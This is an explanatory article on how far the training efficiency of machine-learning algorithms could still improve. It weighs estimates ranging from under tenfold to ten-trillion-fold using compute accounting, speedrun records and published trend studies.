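# How Much More Efficient Machine Learning Algorithms Could Become: The Debate over 10x, 100x and Million-Fold Gains

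## What algorithmic efficiency means, and what gains of 10x, 100x and a million would change

In machine learning, algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a developer needs to train a system to a fixed level of capability. It improves when researchers find a better network design or training procedure, and many accounts also include better training data. Computation is the main physical input to modern AI. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Companies have supplied it by using very large numbers of specialised chips. Better algorithms can let them reach the same capability with fewer chips.

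Researchers disagree widely about the headroom, the factor by which better software could still reduce the computation or data needed for a given capability. Some believe that the core algorithms of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can improve only a little further. Others argue for a factor of a million, and one estimate puts the ultimate limit at ten trillion. Part of this spread reflects disagreement about evidence, but much of it arises because the participants count different things and compare them with different ideals.

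### Training compute and the capability curve

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. Researchers write these large totals in shorthand, where 1e26 means 10 to the power 26, and call a factor of ten an order of magnitude. The largest training run in Epoch AI's public records, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5e26 FLOP.

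Suppose a developer trains the same kind of model several times, with more compute each time, and tests each version. Plotting the scores against training compute gives a rising curve. Anson Ho, in a newsletter essay for Epoch AI, defines software progress as a shift of this curve to the left, meaning that a better method reaches each score with less compute. The size of the shift is the compute multiplier, the factor by which an innovation cuts the compute needed for the same result. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that leading companies regularly find compute multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes of about 2, and very occasionally of about 10.

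A developer can use such a gain in two ways. If an old method needs 1e24 FLOP to reach a certain score and a new one needs 2.5e23, the multiplier is 4. A developer with 1e24 FLOP can match the old score with a quarter of that compute, or use all of it on the new method and get a model as good as the old method would have produced with 4e24 FLOP. The 4e24 FLOP is the model's effective compute, which is its actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. OpenAI has compared this adjustment to correcting money for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012.

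Companies mostly take the second option. According to Amodei, more intelligent systems are so valuable that developers put the whole saving into smarter models and spend more on training than before. An efficiency gain therefore does not necessarily reduce the number of chips companies buy.

In an early attempt to quantify these ideas, Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI measured how much training compute later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Their paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, reports that the requirement had fallen 44-fold by 2019. They also multiplied the 25-fold gain reached by 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs since 2012, which gave a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They described this product as more speculative than their measurements. Even the measured gain depends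 on the chosen baseline. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images, and the gain would have been 30-fold if its training had stopped there.

The picture of a curve sliding sideways also assumes that an innovation saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which is often false. Scale-dependent innovations have compute multipliers that grow as training runs get larger, so they make the curve steeper as well as moving it. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the hypothetical case of an algorithm worth 2x at 1e15 FLOP and 1,000x at 1e25. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is a real example. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, compares it with the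 LSTM, the design it replaced. In the results that Ho reproduces for Epoch AI, the Transformer's advantage is 6.3-fold at 1e15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3e16. A multiplier or an estimate of headroom is therefore incomplete without a scale, a level of capability and an older method for comparison.

### Compute, data, running costs and energy

The debate often conflates training compute, training data, the cost of running a finished model, and energy use. A million-fold gain in one is not equivalent to a million-fold gain in another.

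Savings in compute and data are the easiest to confuse, since a model that reads less text would seem to need less arithmetic. Training a standard language model takes roughly 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. A model with a trillion parameters and about 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1e26 FLOP to train. If D falls by a factor of a million and nothing else changes, compute falls by the same factor. But a learner that needs less data may well need more computation per token. If it needs 10,000 times more, a million-fold saving in data yields only a hundredfold saving in compute.

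This trade-off already appears in the record of image classifiers. GoogLeNet, a 2014 design, matched AlexNet with 11 times fewer passes through the data, but each pass took about 2.6 times more computation, and the net gain that Hernandez and Brown calculated was 4.3-fold. (Fewer passes over one fixed collection of images is, moreover, a weaker achievement than learning from fewer images.)

Sample efficiency describes how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and the best-known million-fold claim is about this kind of efficiency. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood, whereas frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. The upper part of that range gives a ratio approaching a million. Patel also calculates from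 a published scaling law that giving a model of the present kind unlimited parameters would reduce the data it needs for the same result by a factor of only about ten. Such a model would also need unlimited compute, so this gain in sample efficiency would mean lower compute efficiency.

A developer pays for training once but pays for inference, which means running the trained model, at every use. The two have sometimes improved together. ShuffleNet, an image classifier from 2017, matched AlexNet with 21 times less training compute and, by Hernandez and Brown's count, 18 times less computation per use. One can also improve without the other. The price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Much of that decline may owe little to cheaper training.

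One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites for Epoch AI, kept 97% of the larger model's capability and used about 3% of its training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Ho points out that distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't let a developer go beyond them with the same compute. Recurring disputes in the field include whether such gains count as algorithmic efficiency and whether better data counts as a better algorithm.

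Claims about running a model can sound like claims about training one. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that a single retail gaming chip would probably be enough to run human-level AI at human speed. This claim doesn't cover the computation needed to produce such a system.

Energy use depends on hardware as well as software. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, therefore treat FLOP per joule as a property of chips and estimate its limits separately. The familiar energy comparison with the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, combines the two. Take a 1e26 FLOP training run on chips that each draw 700 watts and deliver 4e14 useful FLOP per second. The chips alone use about 9,000 times as much energy as a brain does in thirty years. If the brain's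 learning over that time amounts to 1e24 FLOP, the uncertain figure used by Davidson and colleagues, then only a factor of 100 comes from the brain doing fewer operations. The remaining factor of about 90 comes from using less energy per operation, which is a difference in hardware.

### Three yardsticks for "optimal"

Headroom is a distance, and it needs an end point as well as a unit. At least three end points are in use.

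The nearest point of comparison is the best possible version of the present approach, a Transformer trained on large amounts of text with every design choice and setting tuned as well as it can be. The human brain is a more distant one. Its existence proves that some learning procedure can reach human skill with the brain's data and operations, although nobody has shown that engineers can reproduce that procedure on chips. The most distant is the limit for any possible algorithm, which has no working example and which researchers can only estimate by argument.

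Even with the human brain as the fixed benchmark, the estimated room for improvement depends on which model is compared with it. If a human lifetime of learning takes 1e24 FLOP, a 1e26 training run uses 100 times as much compute as a person, and Grok 4 used about 500 times as much. Davidson and colleagues start from a hypothetical future model trained with 1e29 FLOP, which makes the brain five orders of magnitude more efficient. They then add 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain itself, such as better learning material, for a total of 9 to 17. The midpoint, 13, is the source of the ten-trillion-fold estimate. The same reasoning applied to a 1e26 run would give 6 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and colleagues describe their work as a rough research note.

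One can therefore consistently hold that headroom is small by one measure and very large by another, as Byrnes does. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he argues that researchers quickly get close to the ceiling of any given approach, including language models. He also expects a different kind of AI to eventually replace language models and to need very little compute to reach general human-level ability from scratch, so his argument about ceilings should not be read as a forecast for AI as a whole.

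### What the three sizes of gain mean in chips and days

Gains of 10x, 100x and a million are easier to compare when converted into the amount of equipment a training run needs. The calculations here assume a chip that delivers 4e14 useful FLOP per second, about 40% of the peak arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. The share of peak speed that a training run achieves is called utilisation. A run of 1e26 FLOP on 100,000 such chips takes 1e26 ÷ (100,000 × 4e14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The last column of the table prices the chips at $3 an hour each, close to the rate implied by a small training run that Byrnes cites, which used eight H100s for three hours and cost $73.

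| Efficiency gain | Training compute | Chips | Time | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1e26 FLOP | 100,000 | 29 days | about $210 million |
| 10x | 1e25 FLOP | 10,000 | 29 days | about $21 million |
| 100x | 1e24 FLOP | 1,000 | 29 days | about $2.1 million |
| 1,000,000x | 1e20 FLOP | 1 | 3 days | about $210 |

With a tenfold gain, the run would still take a well-funded company. With a hundredfold gain, many firms and some universities could afford it. With a millionfold gain, it would cost as much as a household appliance, and rules that depend on tracking large stocks of chips would no longer work for a run of this size.

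Developers could instead keep their chips and use the gain to train better models. With compute growing fivefold a year, a 10x improvement would be equivalent to about 17 months of that growth, a 100x improvement to nearly three years, and a million-fold improvement to about eight and a half years.

The table covers only the final training run, not the many experiments and failed attempts involved in development. Amodei objected for this reason to comparisons based on the $6 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for training one model, because the company reportedly owned chips worth about $1 billion. Someone copying a published recipe would avoid most of the expense of discovering it. The bottom row also assumes that the model fits on the chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and a trillion parameters at the usual 16-bit precision take up 2,000 gigabytes, so a million-fold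 saving in arithmetic would also need a large saving in memory.

A fall in price does not by itself show that algorithms have improved, because cheaper cloud services, newer chips and higher utilisation also lower the cost of training. Raising utilisation from 40% to the maximum of 100%, for example, would shorten a run by a factor of 2.5 and leave its FLOP count unchanged. In a public contest to train an image classifier to a set accuracy, the cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a factor of 184. Hernandez and Brown found that the FLOP needed for the same accuracy fell only tenfold over about four years.

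### Four positions

Byrnes is the main proponent of the view that language-model algorithms are near a ceiling. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have probably raised efficiency less than tenfold, excluding the Transformer itself and one correction to how developers sized their models. Amodei and researchers at Epoch AI hold that efficiency multiplies several-fold every year, though Ho attributes much of the measured gain to better data and larger scale. Patel argues that current models use up to a million times as much data as humans do to learn. Davidson and colleagues think algorithms could ultimately become far more efficient than the brain.

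Byrnes and Amodei directly contradict each other, because both describe the same family of models over much the same years. Patel disagrees with Byrnes less than you might expect from their numbers. He doubts that sample efficiency has improved much in recent years, and could accept that past gains were tenfold without lowering his million-fold figure.

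## The case that language-model algorithms have improved about tenfold and are near a ceiling

Byrnes reaches his estimate of less than tenfold by defining the algorithm narrowly. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he sorts the advances since 2018 into categories, one of which is the core learning algorithm: the design of the network, the rule that adjusts its parameters, and the settings developers choose for both. He puts longer inputs, more efficient use of chips, better data and new kinds of training in other categories. Byrnes wrote the essay quickly, has never trained a language model, and raised his estimate once after readers objected.

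### The core learning algorithm

The biggest advance came at the start of the period, when the Transformer replaced the LSTM, a change that Byrnes thinks made a huge difference. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, so it can't work on a later token until it has finished the earlier ones. A Transformer uses attention, which passes information directly to each token from the tokens before it, and during training it processes all the tokens of a passage at once.

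The sizing correction that Byrnes excludes along with the Transformer came in 2022, when Chinchilla scaling replaced an earlier rule called Kaplan scaling. The Kaplan rule had led developers to build models with too many parameters and train them on too little text. Under the Chinchilla rule, developers increase parameters and text together. Byrnes suggests that the mistake lasted for years because it made little difference until training runs became very large, and because finding it took many expensive runs.

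The largest item Byrnes does count is the mixture of experts. An ordinary network uses all its parameters to process each token. A mixture-of-experts network divides parts of its layers into many blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, according to NVIDIA. That is an 18-fold reduction in active parameters, but the compute multiplier is much smaller, because a mixture-of-experts model performs worse than an ordinary network with the same total number of parameters. Byrnes credits the technique with a factor of 2, or perhaps 3 with DeepSeek's refinements.

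Five smaller changes together contribute less than 1.5x, a figure that Byrnes takes from the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues:

- SwiGLU adds gates inside each layer, so that one signal can strengthen or weaken another.
- Pre-RMSNorm rescales the numbers that enter each layer to keep them in a steady range.
- Rotary encoding marks a token's position by rotating the list of numbers that represents it, which lets attention depend on the distance between tokens.
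- Cosine decay shrinks the parameter adjustments along a smooth curve as training proceeds.
- Better tokenizers split the same text into fewer pieces, though the difference between GPT-2's tokenizer and a recent one is only 0 to 15%.

Byrnes allows another factor of 2 for tricks those experiments didn't cover, such as the Muon optimiser and shortcut connections of adjustable strength between layers. The product is 3 × 1.5 × 2 = 9, or 6 with the lower figure for mixtures of experts. A tenfold gain over eight years is about 33% a year.

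Multiplying the items assumes that each works independently, but the experiments suggest that they partly depend on each other. Removing one modern component at a time did more damage than going back to the whole older package. Measuring the components separately and multiplying the results would therefore overestimate the total.

### Longer inputs, faster chips and better data

Attention uses a lot of memory on long inputs because the model stores information about every earlier token for each of its attention heads, the parallel units that carry out the operation. In 2019 researchers introduced multi-query attention, in which all the heads share one store. This saved a lot of memory but gave worse results, and two later designs recovered most of the lost quality. Another technique, YaRN, adapts a model trained mostly on short passages to long ones with little extra training. Byrnes thinks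 these advances are probably very important but has no figure for them, so his tenfold estimate doesn't measure their contribution.

Byrnes's next category, optimisation, covers work that fits a training run to particular hardware. FlashAttention reorders attention's arithmetic so that the chip moves less data to and from its memory, which made some training setups three times faster. Quantisation represents numbers with fewer bits. Byrnes guesses that such work could speed up a careless first implementation about 20-fold, and could still give a threefold speedup many months later. Most of this work leaves the FLOP count unchanged.

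Optimisation has a hard limit, because utilisation can't exceed 100% and a number can't have fewer than one bit. Full utilisation would make a run now at 40% 2.5 times faster. Replacing its 16-bit numbers with one-bit numbers would make it at most another 16 times faster, if halving the bits doubled the speed. The combined limit is 40x, and real runs are unlikely to come near it because such coarse numbers would damage learning. A trend of tenfold every two years would reach 40x in a little over three years.

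In a comment on the essay, a reader collected utilisation figures from published training runs, and they have hardly changed.

| Training run | Year | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | 1 V100 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | about 6,000 TPU v4 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | about 16,000 H100 | 38–43% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | about 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | about 32,000 H100 | 39% |

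Engineers have to keep improving the software just to hold utilisation steady, because faster chips and larger clusters spend more of their time waiting for data. Mixtures of experts make this harder. As NVIDIA explains, the experts sit on different chips, so every mixture-of-experts layer has to send each token to its experts and collect the results. Byrnes warns that these software improvements are easy to count twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation falls from 60% to 40%, and better software restores it to 60%. If the company counts the restoration as a 1.5x algorithmic gain and also multiplies by the full growth in chips, it overstates its progress.

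Data is another category. Companies filter out poor text, use strong models to produce training material for weaker ones, and pay experts to write examples. Byrnes accepts that this raises benchmark scores and therefore reduces the compute needed to reach a given score, but he doesn't know by how much.

### Why researchers might approach the ceiling quickly

Byrnes's general view is that researchers soon get close to the best the available hardware and data allow, a view he loosely associates with the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In a 2018 passage that Byrnes quotes, Christiano imagined giving good graduate students from 1990 the hardware, data and software tools of 2017. He thought 20 of them could plausibly come close to the state of the art within three years. This would take 60 person-years of work, far less than the field had spent on algorithms in the meantime.

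The rival view is that any such task has a very large number of possible improvements, which take thousands of person-years to find and together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude. Byrnes thinks the history of language models favours the first view, though he calls this weak evidence. The long use of Kaplan scaling fits his account fairly well, since researchers missed a large gain where testing was unusually expensive.

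Christiano's thought experiment doesn't establish a ceiling, however. If the students succeeded, they would show that the methods of 2017 were easy to find once the hardware existed, but a longer search might still have found much better ones. To test whether much better methods exist, researchers need a task that stays fixed while many people look for better ways to do it.

### Nanochat and the 600-fold fall in the cost of GPT-2

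One comparison holds only the test score constant and lets everything else change, including the hardware. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, for about $43,000. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used nanochat, a small open training program, to train a model that beat GPT-2's score on CORE, which combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. The training took 3.04 hours on eight H100s and cost about $73. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Karpathy put the fall in cost at 600-fold over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

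Byrnes divides the 600x into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from the core algorithm, 2.5x from optimisation and 8x from data. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas nanochat uses educational text selected far more carefully. Byrnes chose these numbers to show that his account could explain the total, and he didn't measure them.

Other reasonable inputs give a different answer. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach estimates that the hardware cost of a FLOP fell about 11-fold between 2019 and 2024. He also estimates that better data and more sensible use of it gave about a 3-fold saving when Karpathy reproduced the largest GPT-2 model in 2024. If the optimisation factor stays at 2.5, combining these figures with Byrnes's gives a gain of about 3x to 13x from the core algorithm. The nanochat result is therefore consistent with a gain of less than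 tenfold but doesn't confirm it.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a much better controlled test. It is an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues, 2024) sets a target loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. At a loss of 3.28, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among e^3.28, or about 27, equally likely tokens. Contestants may change the network and the training method but not the stream of training text, and they must repeat their runs often enough to rule out luck.

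Karpathy's baseline of May 2024 took 45 minutes. The table gives the five largest gains of 2024 and the latest record, from October 2026.

| Date | Main changes | Time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Tuned learning rate, rotary encoding | 45 → 31.4 min | 1.43x |
| October 2024 | Muon optimiser | 31.4 → 24.9 min | 1.26x |
| October 2024 | New activation function, normalised attention, better starting values | 22.3 → 15.2 min | 1.47x |
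| November 2024 | Extra shortcut connections, limits on extreme outputs | 10.8 → 8.2 min | 1.32x |
| November 2024 | FlexAttention, a tool for efficient attention over longer inputs | 7.2 → 5.03 min | 1.43x |
| October 2026 | Retrieved n-gram hints | 39.9 → 6.7 s | 6.0x |

Until the last row, the contest seemed to show diminishing returns. Contestants gained a factor of 15 in the first eight months and 4.5 in the next 21. The record stayed near three minutes until July 2025, and a commenter on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* recalled a general impression that the contest had saturated. Progress then resumed in small steps. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists 25 consecutive records that cut the time from 180.8 to 132.2 seconds, none by more than 3.6%. Together they gave a 1.37x speedup, less than the tuned learning rate and rotary encoding had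 given in a single step.

The contest also has a narrower version in which entrants may change only the optimiser and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how AI agents made about 10,000 training runs on this version in two weeks. They reduced the number of training steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930. Such a small gain is what one would expect near a ceiling, at least for an approach that agents can explore by adjusting one part of the training recipe.

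Brunborg's record-setting method retrieves information about n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens, and gives it to the network as hints. It improved the record by more than all the earlier records since the start of 2025 combined, and brought the total speed-up to about 400x. Progress had already picked up before this, with the record improving by a factor of about 2.1 in the seven months after March 2026, as much as in the fourteen months before.

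More efficient use of the chips can't explain a gain of this size. The baseline trained a model of 124 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, which takes about 6 × 1.24e8 × 1e10 = 7.4e18 FLOP. In 6.7 seconds, eight H100s running at full speed in 8-bit arithmetic could perform only about 1.1e17 FLOP, so the timed run used at least 70 times fewer operations than the baseline.

Both this and the record before Brunborg are hard to reconcile with a gain of less than tenfold in the core algorithm. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by March 2026 and a total speed-up of 31x. The data and hardware were fixed throughout, and in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* Gundlach attributes all but about 1.1x of the improvement to using fewer FLOP. The baseline resembled the GPT-2 of 2019, so the 31x represents roughly seven years of progress, and Gundlach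 puts the rate at about 1.6x a year. The 31x is still more than three times Byrnes's upper figure.

Much of this gain came from catching up with existing research. METR attributes 6.7x to methods that contestants imported from that research, 3.0x to adaptations of existing methods, and 1.6x to ideas invented for the contest. Byrnes could fairly say that two years of open competition added little that was new, but the imported and adapted methods alone multiply to 20x, twice his limit for the entire period.

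Byrnes's best defence is that tricks for very small models may not work on large ones. Jordan and colleagues agree that some of theirs are unlikely to. When they scaled their October 2024 method up to 1.5 billion parameters, it was 2.5 times cheaper than Karpathy's baseline at that size, compared with a speed-up of about 3.5x on the small model. Gundlach also finds slightly larger gains at the smaller scale. The gain from n-gram hints is less likely to carry over. Small models spend much of their short training learning which tokens commonly follow each other, whereas a frontier model learns this early in a very long run, so most of the sixfold gain may disappear at scale. The speedrun suggests that Byrnes's figure is too low for small models, but it doesn't settle whether the figure is too low for frontier models.

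Gundlach expects the contest to reach a limit eventually, but thinks efficiency could first improve by several more orders of magnitude, especially if contestants make larger changes to the design.

### Objections to the accounting

Readers of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objected that it considered too few innovations. One estimated that the field had produced more than 40, and listed methods from DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested. These included training a model to predict several tokens at once and balancing the work among experts without an extra penalty term. Gundlach replied that his experiments covered only innovations up to 2023, and that he considered some of the later ones important. Byrnes accepted part of the criticism and raised his estimate of the gain beyond the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling from 3–5x to about 10x.

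A long list of innovations can still add up to a modest total gain. Speedrun records up to March 2026 improved the time by about 4.5% on average, and 40 gains of that size would compound to only about a sixfold speedup.

The same reader argued that Muon alone gave a gain of about 2x. Muon is an optimiser, the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments of its parameters. It takes each matrix of proposed adjustments and makes them about equally strong in every direction, so that a few dominant directions don't crowd out the rest. If the matrix factors as USVᵀ, where S holds the strengths, Muon replaces it with approximately UVᵀ. Jordan and colleagues found that this reduced the data needed by a factor of about 1.5 and added less than 2% to the running time. Developers have since used Muon in large models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Byrnes's allowance of 2x for all the later tricks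 includes Muon. If Muon gives 2x by itself at large scale, his total would have to rise above 10x unless the other tricks add very little.

A comparison of older models points to larger hidden gains. Gopher, which DeepMind trained in 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with about a tenth of their compute. The reader took this as evidence of a large compute multiplier that did not come from distillation or from training data aimed at the test. Byrnes replied that Gopher had much better data, including about 20 times as much text from books, and that unpublished methods or better settings could also explain the result. The case shows that training recipes can differ tenfold in efficiency without an obvious cause, which makes any tally of published innovations less reliable.

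Another objection is that Byrnes leaves out post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Post-training includes learning from human ratings and from problems with checkable answers. A small model with post-training can match a larger one without it, so it is reasonable to count this as an efficiency gain. Byrnes agrees that post-training matters a great deal, but he excludes it because he is testing claims about the efficiency of the original training.

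That exclusion leaves out much of what has changed since 2023. OpenAI has published figures for how well its models predict text before post-training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that these figures barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The figures then improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. They don't establish how efficient the algorithms were, because they don't show how much compute or what data each model used.

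Byrnes's ceiling applies only to language models. He expects a different kind of AI to replace them, one that wouldn't depend on training data for its abilities. Because it would also need far less compute, researchers could run experiments cheaply and quickly, and by his reasoning they would approach its ceiling even sooner.

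## The case that efficiency keeps multiplying several-fold a year

Byrnes builds his figure from individual innovations, but most researchers who report faster progress start from finished models. They record how capable each model is, how much compute its developer used and when it came out, then estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given capability has fallen. Their central estimates for language models mostly lie between 3x and 20x a year, compared with Byrnes's rate of about 1.33x.

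The two approaches measure slightly different things, because an estimate from finished models also includes gains from better data and some post-training, which Byrnes's figure excludes.

### Two ways of measuring the trend

One method tracks the least training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. A researcher picks a score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, and finds the first model to reach it. A later model counts only if it reaches that score with less training compute than any earlier model that did. The researcher plots the compute of these models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line to the points. If the line falls by one order of magnitude a year, efficiency is improving tenfold a year. The researcher repeats this for several scores and reports the median or average slope.

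This method assumes little about how compute produces capability, but it needs accurate compute figures and a test that measures the same thing for the earliest and latest models on each line. It also assumes that no model outside the dataset had reached the same capability with less compute at the time. Companies rarely publish their training compute, so the dataset lacks important models, and many lines rest on only a few points.

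The other method fits a formula to all the models at once. A simple version is S = a + b × log₁₀(C) + g × t, where S is the score, C is the training compute and t is the date in years. Tenfold more compute adds b points, and a year of better software adds g points when compute stays the same. A year of better software therefore raises the score as much as multiplying compute by 10^(g/b). If tenfold more compute adds 10 points and a year of better software adds 5, efficiency improves by 10^0.5, or about 3.2x, a year.

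Fitting a formula uses more of the data, but the result depends on the formula. This one assumes that a tenfold increase in compute has the same value at every scale, so it can't represent innovations whose benefit depends on scale. It also assumes that all developers have equally good software on any given date. Anson Ho made that assumption in one of his papers, but in his essay for Epoch AI he now calls it clearly false.

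### The estimates

The 44-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown measured in image classifiers between 2012 and 2019 equals about 1.7x a year. Ho and colleagues (2024) applied both methods to language models released between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, fell about threefold a year, halving every seven or eight months. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also estimated 3x a year, using a statistical model.

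In later work, Ho and colleagues (2025) reported a main estimate of 6x. They also got 20x with a simpler regression and 10x with direct comparisons between models, so the choice of method alone changed the estimate more than threefold.

Aaron Scher (2025) tracked the cheapest models released between 2023 and 2025, using an index that averages ten benchmarks. The median slope was 16x a year, and the weighted average was nearly 60x. Scher forecast about 20x for the following year.

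Amodei's figure is an informal estimate from inside the industry. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* quotes his January 2025 estimate of "maybe ~4x/year" and describes it as a fall in the price of training, which would include some benefit from cheaper hardware. Amodei used it to argue that DeepSeek's low costs were unsurprising. He judged DeepSeek's model to be close to American models 7 to 10 months older. At 4x a year, that delay should reduce the cost by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2.

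| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Image classifiers | 1.7x | none given |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pretraining | 3x | 2x to 40x (95%) |
| Amodei (2025) | Cost of training | about 4x | none given |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pretraining | 6x | 2x to 50x (95%) |
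| Scher (2025), forecast | Mostly pretraining | 20x | 2x to 200x (80%) |
| Ho (2026), best guess | All training | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) |

Ho's best guess of 10x is higher than his papers' main results because he tries to include all of post-training. In 2025, he and a co-author estimated that training models to reason at length before answering gave roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on difficult science and mathematics questions. But there is too little public information about post-training compute to calculate a yearly trend, so the 10x is a judgement, and he acknowledges that it might change.

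Ho is more confident that the rate is at least several-fold, because estimates from different methods and from company insiders all support this. He also compares GPT-3, released in 2020, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025. The two used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b did much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. By comparing its score with those of other GPT models, Ho calculates a gain of 2x to 5x a year.

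### Inefficient models and the speed of catching up

The error ranges of the published estimates extend from about 1.1x to 300x a year, and some of the individual comparisons behind them give absurd annual rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If efficiency kept rising fivefold every month, it would rise 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, in a year. A more sensible interpretation is that OpenAI already had better software than xAI when Grok 4 came out.

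Scher's results have a similar problem. For one score on the index, six record-holders released within seven months gave a slope of about 30,000x a year, while for the next score up, two models released five weeks apart gave 2.1x. A critic argued that the high overall result came from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x, but the median stayed at 16x. The critic withdrew that objection but still considered the method unreliable because the slopes were so scattered.

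The models missing from the data may matter more. OpenAI's o1 came out before Grok 3 and may have reached a similar level with less compute, but Scher had no good compute estimate for it. Including it could have made the line for that level start lower and fall less steeply.

Scher also presents the 16x to 60x as a rate of catching up with existing capabilities, which is different from extending the frontier. Followers can copy published methods or distil a leading model, which cuts the compute they need even if the leader has made little progress. The estimate may therefore describe fairly well how quickly followers' compute needs fall while overstating how quickly the best methods improve. It is also biased upwards because developers increasingly tune models for popular benchmarks, and because reasoning models achieve part of their score by using more compute at inference, which a count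 of training compute omits.

Ho finds it hard to believe that his figure of 10x a year holds over long periods. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so a steady 10x a year would make the later methods about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs look fairly similar. Karpathy's nanochat result is stronger evidence against that rate, because the cost of matching GPT-2 fell 600-fold in seven years, even with cheaper hardware, while 10x a year would have cut it ten-million-fold.

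A rate of 10x therefore can't have applied to small models throughout that period. It could still be right for recent large models if some innovations save more compute at larger scale, or if progress sped up when companies began training models to reason.

### Differences between companies

Differences in software quality can distort a fitted formula even when no single model looks like an outlier. In the earlier example, tenfold more compute added 10 points and a year added 5, which gave 3.2x a year. If the companies with the most compute have the worst software, their models will score lower than their compute would suggest, and the estimated gain from tenfold more compute might fall to 5 points. If the yearly gain stays at 5, the estimated rate rises to 10^(5/5), or 10x a year.

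The estimate can also be too low. If the companies with the most compute also have the best software, some gains from software are counted as gains from compute. With 20 points attributed to each tenfold increase in compute, the estimated rate falls to 10^(5/20), or 1.8x.

Parker Whitfill has argued that this kind of bias could be large in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than Ho's 2025 paper found. Ho accepts that this objection could be devastating. If the factor of nine applies to the exponential growth rate, 6x a year would become about 1.2x, even slower than Byrnes's estimate. Nobody has shown that the bias is that large. To find out, researchers would need to know the training compute of many models from the same companies, so they could compare each company with its own past.

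### Falling prices

The inference cost of reaching a given benchmark score has also been falling, by about 13-fold a year according to a September 2026 estimate from Epoch AI. Several things besides algorithms affect this cost.

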